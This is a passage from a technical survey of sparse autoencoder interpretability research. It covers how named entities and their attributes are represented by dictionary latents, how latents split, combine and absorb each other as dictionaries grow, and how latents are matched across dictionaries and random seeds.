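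Part of the information doesn't seem to be in any latent. After changing some latents, researchers often add the dictionary's reconstruction error back so that nothing else changes. Karvonen and colleagues left the error out because adding it often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02. The error at "Paris" comes from the original vector, so it probably still contains some information that the city is in France.

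In 2026, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, used the same test on the same layer with dictionaries of up to 524,000 latents. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest firings across a batch of tokens, and BeFOND is their own method. The disentangle scores were:

| Dictionary | 16,000 latents | 65,000 | 131,000 | 524,000 |
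|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.751 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 0.731 | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.743 |
| BeFOND | 0.786 | 0.814 | 0.816 | 0.827 |

For the two standard designs, using 32 times as many latents raised the score by less than 0.02. This is evidence against larger dictionaries mainly moving attributes into entity latents, which should lower the scores. But the comparison isn't at equal sparsity, because the best BatchTopK dictionary had an L0 of about 400 at the smallest size and 800 at the largest. More training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. A dictionary of the largest size from Google's Gemma Scope collection scored 0.756 after training on 160 times as much text.

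BeFOND determines which latents are active by adjusting them all together over several steps. An ordinary encoder usually computes each latent's reading separately, so overlapping directions interfere. At "Montreal", for example, the direction for the French language could also make a France latent fire. In BeFOND, once the language latent accounts for that part of the vector, the France latent has nothing left to represent and switches off.

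The step-by-step approach doesn't fully explain BeFOND's score, because another iterative method, which learns its dictionary in a conventional way, scored only 0.685 at the largest size. BeFOND also changes the learning rule so that rarely active latents learn faster, which could help with attributes that few names share. Other training changes have had less effect on this test. *C2R* (2026), which aims to reduce feature splitting and absorption, reports scores similar to those of an unmodified BatchTopK dictionary.

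BeFOND's lead is much larger than the measurement noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma Scope dictionary of 65,000 latents five times with different random seeds. The disentangle score averaged 0.706 (standard deviation 0.001). The cause score averaged 0.676 (standard deviation 0.019), so small differences in cause score between two dictionaries mean little.

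A repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked some other benchmarks on artificial data with known features, but RAVEL can't be checked this way because it needs a real language model that answers questions.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well a dictionary can do without learning meaningful directions. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries of about 74,000 latents on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, but restricted what some of them could learn. Their disentangle scores were:

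| Dictionary | Disentangle score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random values | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random values | 0.63 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random starting values | up to 0.78 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the test can't distinguish learned latents from random ones. The last row seems to support them, but "close" is too strong a word for its directions, which only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 along any direction at right angles to that value, so such a latent could learn a good deal about France.

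The dictionary with fixed decoder directions is a better control, and full training beats it by at least 0.10. But this control still scores above 0.5, even though its directions can't represent anything in particular. With tens of thousands of latents available, a mask can presumably select a set whose random directions add up to roughly the right change. A score of 0.6 is therefore no evidence of attribute latents, and a score of 0.73 is modest evidence. It would also help to report how many latents the mask swaps, because changing Paris's country with two latents would be much better evidence of country latents than changing it with 200.

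### California and the Lakers on the Kobe Bryant prompt

Latents for individual attributes sometimes affect an answer. In the Kobe Bryant example from Claude 3 Sonnet, the California and Lakers latents had large effects on the answer even though they ranked low by activation. These effects don't establish that Bryant's name activates latents for his state and his team.

However, those ranks cover the whole prompt, so they don't show that either latent fired on "Bryant". The words "played basketball is" follow the name, and attention can carry information about Bryant forward to them. The California latent might fire only on those later words, once the model has begun to work out the answer.

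Even if the California latent fired on "Bryant", the wording of the question could be the cause. The words "the capital of the state where" come before the name, so the model's activations may already reflect the request for a state when it reaches "Bryant". The latent's small effect on the answer about his team's rival doesn't show whether the name or the question activates it, because the latent could have been inactive there or active but irrelevant to the answer.

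A cleaner test would put the name first, as in "Kobe Bryant played basketball in the state whose capital is", so that the vector at "Bryant" can't include anything about the question. A researcher could then check whether the California latent fires on "Bryant" and ablate it only there. The location latents that fired on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge are better evidence in one respect, since the picture didn't contain a question about San Francisco. But their firing alone doesn't show that the model uses them to answer questions about where the bridge is.

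### Single latents compared with probes

A latent can track an attribute without controlling the model's answers about it. For example, the latent for references to women tracked gender across many names in a dataset of historical figures, where it stayed off for the men and so distinguished them from the women.

That dataset is part of a collection of 113 classification tasks, many of which have nothing to do with names. Vafaii and colleagues found that the best single latent for each task in the largest BatchTopK dictionary had an average accuracy of 77.3%. The best five latents together had an accuracy of 81.4%, so the information is often spread over several latents.

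Probes that use the whole activation vector generally do better than single latents. On the benchmark's original set of tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography, Chanin measured 72.2% for single latents in Gemma 2 2B. Karvonen and colleagues got 94% from whole-vector probes on Pythia-1B, a smaller model, so the comparison probably doesn't favor the probes. The study that assembled the 113 tasks also found that whole-vector probes beat probes on latents when labels were scarce or wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data.

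Korznikov and colleagues found that the best single latent was right about 70% of the time whether the dictionary was fully trained or had fixed random decoder directions. The encoders were still trained, so a latent could learn to detect an attribute even if its decoder direction was not useful for controlling the model. This is a good reason to test detection and control separately.

Huang and colleagues also trained whole-vector probes on the last token of names in layer 7 of Llama 2. On new cities, the probes identified the continent with 96% accuracy, the country with 78% and the language with 60%. With 158 countries and 159 languages in the data, even 60% is far above chance. A linear classifier can therefore read these facts from the vector at the name, whether or not a dictionary has latents for them. The probe for a laureate's gender reached 93%, but this is less informative because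 more than 90% of laureates are men.

### Shared directions or a poor division

The weak swap scores could come from the model or from the dictionary. The model may represent two attributes in overlapping directions, or compute one from the other in later layers. In either case, no dictionary could separate them at the name. Or the model may represent the attributes separately and the dictionary may mix them.

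The best evidence for the first explanation is that all five supervised methods Huang and colleagues tried had trouble separating the same pairs of attributes. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude. The methods have different training objectives, so this pattern probably comes from the model. If later layers compute the language from the country, then changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. The test would count this as a failure, even though Japanese is the sensible answer for a city in Japan.

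Time zones in the data often have names such as "Asia/Shanghai", so the first word of the answer is the continent. This may explain some of the apparent overlap between attributes, such as why directions that one supervised method learned for the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

For other pairs, the failure to separate attributes seems to come from the dictionary. Supervised methods could separate language from continent. In the Llama 2 results, supervised directions for the country preserved other attributes about twice as often as SAE latents did, while changing the country almost as often. BeFOND trains without labels on the same model activations as the standard dictionaries. At the largest size, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between BatchTopK and the ceiling that Karvonen and colleagues measured. The standard dictionaries must therefore have missed some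 of the separation available in those activations.

Supervised ceilings can be too high, however, because a method that uses labels can memorise individual entities. Huang and colleagues' probes predicted the year of a laureate's prize perfectly when the laureate was in the training data, but with only 8% accuracy for new laureates. The GPT-2 study used the same 40 cities for training and testing, so its 94% may partly reflect memorised cities. The Llama 2 results for new entities avoid this problem, and the supervised method still does better there.

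Researchers can use supervision to isolate a single attribute, even in difficult cases. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses it to separate a city's language from its country and four other attributes in Llama 3.1 8B, and weights language five times as heavily as the others in the training data.

A dictionary can represent a name well and still score low on the swap test. If Paris has its own latent, that latent may reconstruct the vector accurately and let the model answer questions about France, Europe and French. It fails the test because a single direction encodes all of these facts, and separating them would require splitting that direction.

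## What changes as the dictionary grows

The latents that fire on a name depend partly on how many latents the dictionary has, even when the model and layer stay the same. In a larger dictionary, some names gain a latent of their own, some broad latents split into narrower ones, and some latents combine properties that had separate latents in the smaller dictionary.

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily have more latents firing on each token. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with sizes from 768 to 98,304 latents and the same sparsity penalty. L0, the average number of latents active per token, was about 44 at both 6,144 and 98,304 latents, although the reconstruction error fell by 30%. So when a name activates a new latent in a larger dictionary, other latents have usually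 stopped firing on it.

### Which names have their own latent

Templeton and colleagues tested how many members of a class had their own latent in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt that ended in a name and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from its activating texts, and a person judged whether any of the five explanations was specific to the thing named.

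This test can produce both false negatives and false positives. It counts a latent for Richard Feynman as missing if it ranks sixth, and it can count a latent for several physicists as his if the explanation emphasizes him enough.

Coverage increased with dictionary size but was still incomplete in the largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs (about 19) in that dictionary.

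How often a concept appears in text largely determines whether it has a latent. Templeton and colleagues took 100–200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents.

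The largest dictionary has about 12 million live latents, so the threshold is slightly below 1/12,000,000, or about one mention in every 12 million tokens. The table shows what this means in a body of text of 6 billion tokens:

| Dictionary | Live latents | Mentions needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | about 6,000 |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | about 2,200 |
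| 34 million | about 12 million | about 500 |

A town with 1,000 mentions would probably have a latent only in the largest dictionary, and a village with 50 mentions probably wouldn't have one in any of them. The chance of having a latent rises gradually with frequency, so there are exceptions in both directions. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

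The counts are approximate because they come from a search for the exact word. For the element lead, the search also finds the verb. The test used single words with few other common meanings, so the threshold may differ for people's names, which often have two parts and may appear in shortened form later in a text.

A simple model explains why frequency matters. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, suppose that each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. Without a latent for the feature, the dictionary has a loss of 1 each time the feature occurs. With a latent, the loss is only the sparsity penalty, λ. If the feature occurs on a share p of tokens, the latent reduces the loss by an average of p(1 − λ) per token. A dictionary with N latents therefore minimizes its average loss by having one latent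 for each of the N most common features.

Under the same model, coverage could stall. Some features take a continuous range of values, such as positions on a circle, and a dictionary can keep lowering its loss by dividing the circle into smaller arcs with a latent for each. In one simulation that included just one feature that could be divided this way to lower the loss, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

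Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries waste latents in this way. In their experiments, SAEs soon stopped dividing the shape if its points also varied in distance from the centre. The results for Claude 3 Sonnet are mildly reassuring, because the threshold kept falling in step with the growth in live latents. If most of the new latents had gone to a few common features, the threshold should have fallen more slowly.

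A rare town might lack a latent because the model represents it weakly or because it seldom appeared in the dictionary's training data. These explanations are hard to separate because Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text very similar to Claude's own training data. Peng and colleagues provide some evidence that the dictionary's data matters. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, using the same embedding model, and only 26–59% of the decoder directions in one dictionary had a match in another. Latents that were common in both collections were much more likely to match. Since the model was the same, the differences must come from training the dictionary, although some would appear even with the same text.

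A dictionary can represent a subject without having a latent specifically for it. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York State could together identify New York City. Such combinations can distinguish many more things than there are latents. For example, 100 latents can form 4,950 pairs.

A borough without its own latent may still be recognisable from the activations, but a researcher studying it has no single latent to ablate.

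### How broad latents split

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their dictionary of 1 million latents, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The narrower latents' decoder directions are close to the original's, and their meanings are related but more specific.

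The number of San Francisco latents grew at about the same rate as the number of live latents, which rose by factors of 2.7 and 12, so the city's share of live latents hardly changed. This is only one example, and the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that many of the new latents in a larger dictionary can represent subjects that a smaller one already covers.

Larger dictionaries also add latents that do not come from splitting. In the same neighbourhood of directions, the two larger dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes. The smallest has no equivalent, and even its nearest latents seem unrelated to earthquakes.

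The days of the week are a useful case because the narrowest latents should clearly be those for individual days. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, and the discussion that follows it describe a single weekday latent in a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 latents. The dictionary of 49,152 has latents for individual days, such as Monday and Tuesday, and the original weekday direction is close to their average. It also has latents that fire on several days, so the weekday latent does not split cleanly into seven, and a larger dictionary can contain groupings that have no ordinary name.

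Peng and colleagues explain splitting with a family of features in which a general one, pet, is always present with one of two specific ones, dog or cat. The best use of latents depends on how many the dictionary can spare for the family:

- With one latent, the dictionary uses a direction close to "pet" for both animals.
- With two, it uses "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and only one of them fires at a time.
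- With three, it can have separate latents for pet, dog and cat.

The two-latent solution gives related latents similar directions. If "pet", "dog" and "cat" have perpendicular directions of equal length, the cosine between "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat" is 0.5, because half of each direction's squared length comes from "pet". Peng and colleagues suggest that Claude's latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio point in similar directions to the Golden Gate Bridge latent because each combines a particular place with a shared feature for the region.

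If so, the overlap should shrink once the dictionary can represent the shared feature separately. Peng and colleagues found this for latents that detect the first two letters of a word, such as "ab" and "ap". The median cosine between their directions fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of about 33,000 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,000. But the larger dictionary also allowed twice as many active latents per text, so its size may not be the only cause. It is unknown whether the same would happen to the latents for places in San Francisco.

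A broad latent can split even if the model represents both the broad feature and the narrower ones. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that the best solution to the training objective must satisfy, one of which is that no latent fires only when another latent is active. A latent that fired on everything in San Francisco and one that fired only on Alcatraz would break this condition, because Alcatraz is in San Francisco. The objective therefore favours splitting the San Francisco latent or leaving gaps in where it fires.

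### Sorting latents by stitching

Stitching is a way to tell new information from finer versions of old information. Leask and colleagues add latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if a latent represents something the smaller dictionary misses. If the smaller dictionary already represents the same thing, the error should rise because the reconstruction will contain it twice.

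Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they first sort the latents by direction. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller dictionary. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, they call the latent novel if this similarity is below 0.7. Otherwise they call it a reconstruction latent, meaning a copy or finer version of a latent already in the smaller dictionary. For two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, the threshold is 0.4.

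Bussmann and Leask give the results of adding each latent from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768:

| Type of latent | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents fires on "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary, with a cosine of only 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on texts containing "make sure" than on other texts, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

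Adding all 657 novel latents at once lowered the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error is 18% below the smaller one's, so the novel latents provided about half of that improvement without retraining.

The remaining latents can replace their counterparts. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two dictionaries whenever their cosine exceeded the threshold, then swapped each linked group together. Adding novel latents raised L0, while swapping the linked groups lowered it on average. The researchers alternated these steps to move gradually from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288, and the error fell along the way.

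The results are good evidence that larger dictionaries contain both kinds of latent. The exact proportions are less informative because they depend on a threshold that Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. Nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error, so many of them must add something.

Stitching can misclassify latents for related entities. Suppose the smaller dictionary has a San Francisco latent, and the larger one has an Alcatraz latent whose direction is an equal mix of the San Francisco and Alcatraz features. If the two features are perpendicular, the cosine between the latents is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Stitching would then classify the Alcatraz latent as a finer version of the San Francisco latent, although the smaller dictionary contains nothing about Alcatraz.

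### Latents that combine properties

Some latents in the larger dictionaries had high cosine similarity with several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues suggest that these latents combine properties that the smaller dictionary represents separately. Splitting alone doesn't explain the similarities, because a latent split off from one broad latent should resemble only that latent.

Their example is a model that represents coloured shapes, with three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe every object, but it needs two active latents each time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" latent.

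The sparsity penalty is lower when a single latent represents "blue square" than when separate latents represent "blue" and "square". If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1, the separate latents have a total firing strength of 2. A single latent along their sum produces the same vector at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. A TopK dictionary has no sparsity penalty, but the combined latent still frees one of the k places for another latent.

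This argument holds even if blue objects are no more likely to be square than other objects. But latents for combinations appear mainly in large dictionaries, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Representing 100 nationalities and 50 occupations separately would take 150 latents, while representing every pair would take 5,000.

The argument depends on how steady the strengths are. Suppose "blue" is present at strength 2 and "square" at strength 1. The combined latent can only write equal amounts of both, so its best reconstruction has 1.5 of each, with a squared error of 0.5. Separate latents avoid this error. Peng and colleagues prove a related theorem about dictionaries that rebuild every vector exactly. If the strengths vary freely enough, no such dictionary can use fewer active latents than one built from the model's own features.

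The attributes of a named entity may well appear in steady proportions. Einstein is always a physicist and always from Germany, and the model may write these attributes at his name in much the same ratio whatever the sentence is about. A single Einstein latent would then reconstruct the vector almost as well as separate attribute latents, with a lower sparsity penalty. This would favour an Einstein latent even if the model stores only a collection of attributes for him, so finding one can't show whether the model also has a separate feature for his identity.

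### The parts of the Einstein latent

If large dictionaries combine properties, we should be able to take the combinations apart. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on the model's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The reconstruction used about four meta-latents per direction on average and explained 55% of the variance.

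That is far more than chance would give. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and if the directions were random, four components out of 2,304 would probably explain less than 10%. The published examples also look meaningful:

| Latent | Descriptions of its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | German; science and scientists; fame; electricity; astronomy and space; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | sports; sports leagues; Ireland; actions and activities; an initial R |
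| Android operating system | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

In a wider test, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, and picking out Einstein from a list of German scientists would be harder.

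The meta-latents also resemble latents in ordinary small dictionaries. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from a smaller SAE and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction became slightly worse. A small dictionary with no Einstein latent may therefore represent him with several latents like those in the table.

The meta-SAE finds directions that a latent shares with other latents, and latents can share a direction because of a common attribute, a loose association or a similar spelling. The table is therefore not simply a list of facts that the model stores about each subject. Some of Einstein's entries, such as "German" and "science and scientists", do describe him, but the capital E belongs to his name. Android is an operating system, not a Californian city, though its developer, Google, is based in one.

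The size of the meta-SAE also limits what it can find. It reconstructs each of 49,152 latent directions from four meta-latents, so each meta-latent is used for about 85 latents on average, which leaves no room for one that represents only Einstein. Whatever distinguishes him from other German scientists would have to be in the 45% of the variance that the reconstruction leaves out. The decomposition can therefore show that the Einstein latent shares directions with other latents, but not that it consists only of those shared directions.

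A researcher could test whether the "German" part of the Einstein latent's direction acts as an attribute of Einstein by subtracting it wherever the latent fires, then asking the model about his birthplace and his profession. If only the birthplace answers got worse, the part would behave like an attribute. If neither set of answers changed, it might only reflect a resemblance to other latents. Leask and colleagues decomposed the directions but did not run this kind of test.

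How much latents combine properties depends partly on training. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trains a small meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalises the main SAE for directions that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. In GPT-2 large, this reduced the average size of φ, a measure of correlation between latents, by 7.5%. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an SAE trained without the penalty. The effect is modest, and the results don't show whether entity latents in particular became easier to interpret.

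### When two latents count as the same

Claims about splitting and new latents depend on how a study matches latents across dictionaries. Most of the studies above compare decoder directions, often with a threshold of 0.7. But two latents can have nearly the same decoder direction and fire on different tokens.

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare three ways latents can be similar. Latents can have similar decoder directions, fire on the same tokens with similar strength, or have similar effects on the model's output when ablated. They prove that two latents can share a decoder direction but never fire together, or always fire together in the same proportion but have perpendicular decoder directions.

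Splitting makes matching by direction and matching by firing disagree. Suppose a San Francisco latent splits into eleven latents that write the same direction as the original and divide its firings equally, with only one active at a time. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the firing similarity between the old latent and each new one is the square root of the new one's share, which here is √(1/11), or about 0.30. Matching by firing with a threshold of 0.7 would therefore find no matches, even though all eleven latents match the original perfectly by direction.

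Suvorikova and colleagues therefore allow partial matches between latents. They give each latent a weight based on its average squared firing strength, then distribute the weight in one dictionary among similar latents in the other so that every latent's weight is fully used. In the San Francisco example, each new latent would receive one eleventh of the old one's weight.

Two small dictionaries for TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, contain a real case of partial matching. One latent in each dictionary responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, the matching method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this was only 54.76% of the second's total. The second latent therefore seems to cover nearly everything the first does and a good deal more. A simple list of matches would not show this difference.

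Matching by effect is stricter. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) studies dictionaries for the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a latent and, separately, its closest match in a dictionary trained from another random seed. The pair passed if the difference between the two changes in the model's output was at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a dictionary with random decoder directions.

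Li also gives a formula for how far apart two latents are at the layer where the dictionary reads the model:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two latents' decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between their firing strengths across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Comparing this error with a limit of 0.25 correctly predicted the output test's result for at least 98.7% of pairs in each setting.

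A decoder threshold of 0.7 is lenient under this formula. The best possible value of r is cρ, which gives an error of 1 − (cρ)². This is at most 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.87, so two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 exceed an error of 0.25 even if they fire on the same tokens. A match at that level shows that two latents are related, but an ablation result for one may not apply to the other. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter rule: encoder and decoder matching must pick the same pair, and both cosines must exceed 0.7.

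### Changes that come from the random seed

Dictionaries of the same size also differ from one another. Before attributing a change in a name's latents to dictionary size, a researcher needs to know how much would change if only the random starting weights were different. Peng and colleagues measured both for Google's gemini-embedding-2:

| Dictionary size | Matched in a dictionary of the same size with another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 |
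|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

Nearly half of the directions in the 32,768-latent dictionary had no match even in a dictionary of the same size trained with a different random seed. Most of the apparent change between this dictionary and the larger ones could therefore be due to the seed. The 512-latent dictionary was much more stable across seeds, so the directions it loses in larger dictionaries are better evidence that size has an effect.

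Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, to see which latents reappeared. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Many latents reappeared in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

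The unstable latents fired less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They were also more likely to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents.

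The unstable latents in different dictionaries occupied much the same region of the activation space, even though individual directions didn't reappear, so they were not just noise. The dictionaries seem to have divided the same information differently.

Entity latents could be stable or unstable. They are rare, as unstable latents typically are, but they respond to meaning, which is more typical of stable ones. The study doesn't report results for names separately, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents probably has few for particular people or places. In Peng and colleagues' larger dictionaries, common latents were considerably more likely to persist, so latents for rarely mentioned entities are probably the least reliable.

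### Whether there is one true list of entity latents

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size provides a canonical set of latents, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features, each with its own latent. Leask and colleagues used stitching to show that small dictionaries are incomplete, and meta-SAEs to show that latents in large ones can often be divided. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries much smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

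Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that the model does build its vectors from a fixed set of features and prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold them all will still learn the most common ones. Larger dictionaries should then keep these and add rarer ones. This prediction fits the finding that 72.6% of directions persisted from the dictionary of 4,096. The figure for a second embedding model was similar (69.4%).

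Larger dictionaries can also separate an entity from a word. In Peng and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 latents, one latent responds partly to spelling and fires on the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers film and toy franchise. In their dictionary of 131,072 latents, the franchise has its own latent. It fires on a question about Autobots and Decepticons, the robots in the franchise, while the latents for the word and for electrical transformers fire weakly or not at all. Growth has the opposite effect in the "blue square" case, where it combines properties that were separate.

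Which of these happens probably depends on sparsity as well as size. Peng and colleagues' theorem requires the dictionary to allow as many active latents as the input has features. A dictionary that allows fewer has to combine some features. They predict that the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet are too sparse and that allowing more active latents would separate some of the combined features.

Dorrell's results suggest the opposite for extremely large dictionaries. With the standard penalty on firing strength, a dictionary with enough latents will keep refining its categories until each distinct direction in the data has its own latent. The Golden Gate Bridge might then have one latent that fires in travel guides and another that fires in engineering textbooks, if the model's vectors differ between them, so no dictionary size would complete the list of entities.

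These results don't strictly contradict each other, because Dorrell considers dictionaries with room for every direction in a finite dataset, while Peng and colleagues' main theorem concerns dictionaries with fewer latents than the model has features. It is unclear which result better describes dictionaries of practical size. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, and they name residual streams as a natural next step.

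Their test with cities also shows that enlarging the dictionary may not produce the latents a researcher wants. A larger dictionary can have latents for more cities, but when they gave the embedding model only a city's name, no dictionary size reliably had a latent for its continent. They had to ask "what continent is [city] in" to find a continent latent.

If a stable list exists, each dictionary finds only the more common part of it. Any sufficiently large dictionary is likely to have a latent for a well-known entity, though that latent may combine different properties or be one of several that represent the entity. For rarer entities, a missing latent is better evidence that they seldom appear in the training text than that the model doesn't know them. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, including the 40% for which Templeton and colleagues found no latent.

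## How entity latents absorb category latents

Once a name has its own latent, a category latent that used to fire on the name may stop doing so, which is called feature absorption. A latent for cities might fire on Lyon, Osaka and thousands of other names but not on Paris, because the Paris latent's direction now includes the city direction. The city latent's strongest examples are all still cities, so its label looks right.

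### Why absorption lowers the training loss

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it can lower an SAE's loss. Their proof concerns a parent feature and a child feature that occurs only when the parent does. Suppose the parent is "city", with direction c, and the child is "Paris", with direction p, where c and p are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation vector is c + p at the name Paris, c at the name of any other city, and zero elsewhere.

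The dictionary has two latents without biases. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how far absorption has gone:

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| City | c − δp | c |
| Paris | p | p + δc |

At δ = 0, each latent reads and writes its own feature. As δ rises, the Paris latent writes more of the city direction, and the city latent's encoder subtracts a matching amount whenever Paris is present:

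| Name | City latent | Paris latent | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another city | 1 | 0 | c |
| Paris | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)c + (p + δc) = c + p |

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, so only the sparsity penalty changes. If p₁₁ is the share of tokens that name Paris and p₁₀ the share that name another city, the average total firing strength is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Suppose Paris accounts for 1% of tokens and other cities for 9%. These shares are far too high for real text, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The loss is then 0.11 without absorption and 0.10 with full absorption. Any increase in δ lowers the loss, and at δ = 1 the city latent doesn't fire on Paris.

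The proof counts firing strengths only, whereas the loss given at the start multiplies each one by the length of the latent's decoder direction. Absorption makes the Paris latent's direction longer, √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, so the cost at each mention of Paris becomes

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises, because its slope, −1 + δ/√(1 + δ²), is always negative. The average penalty falls from 0.11 to about 0.104. Weighting by length removes about two-fifths of the reduction, but absorption still lowers the penalty.

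The same arithmetic suggests that combining latents may reduce the sparsity penalty more for real names. If Paris's own direction has strength 5 and the city direction has strength 1, the penalty is 6 with separate latents and √26, or about 5.1, with a combined one. That is a reduction of 0.9 per mention, compared with 0.59 when both strengths are 1. Paris also belongs to several categories, such as capitals, places in France and tourist destinations. With four shared directions and one of its own, all perpendicular and at strength 1, the penalty is 5 with separate latents and √5, or about 2.2, with a single Paris latent. If the single latent were used, none of the four shared latents would fire on Paris.

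Absorption helps TopK dictionaries too, because it frees one of their k places.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proof is narrow. It compares only dictionaries of this one form and assumes perpendicular directions and constant strengths. It therefore shows that absorption beats a clean separation of the two features, but not that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

### The toy model and partial absorption

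Chanin and colleagues tested SAE training on artificial activations built from four known features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present 25% of the time, and the other three were each present 5% of the time. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly.

The researchers then made one of the rarer features (the child) occur only when the common feature (the parent) did, while keeping the child's overall rate at 5%. The SAE now learned the absorbed arrangement, in which the parent's latent fired only when the child was absent and the child's latent output the sum of both features' directions. The two remaining features kept clean latents. Since nothing else had changed, the dependence between parent and child must have caused the absorption. A similar experiment with a BatchTopK dictionary and 12 features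 gave the same pattern.

After absorption, the parent latent's encoder and decoder no longer point in the same direction. In the derivation above, at δ = 1, the city latent's encoder points along c − p and its decoder along c, so their cosine similarity is 0.71. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could help detect absorption without labels, although encoders and decoders can differ for other reasons.

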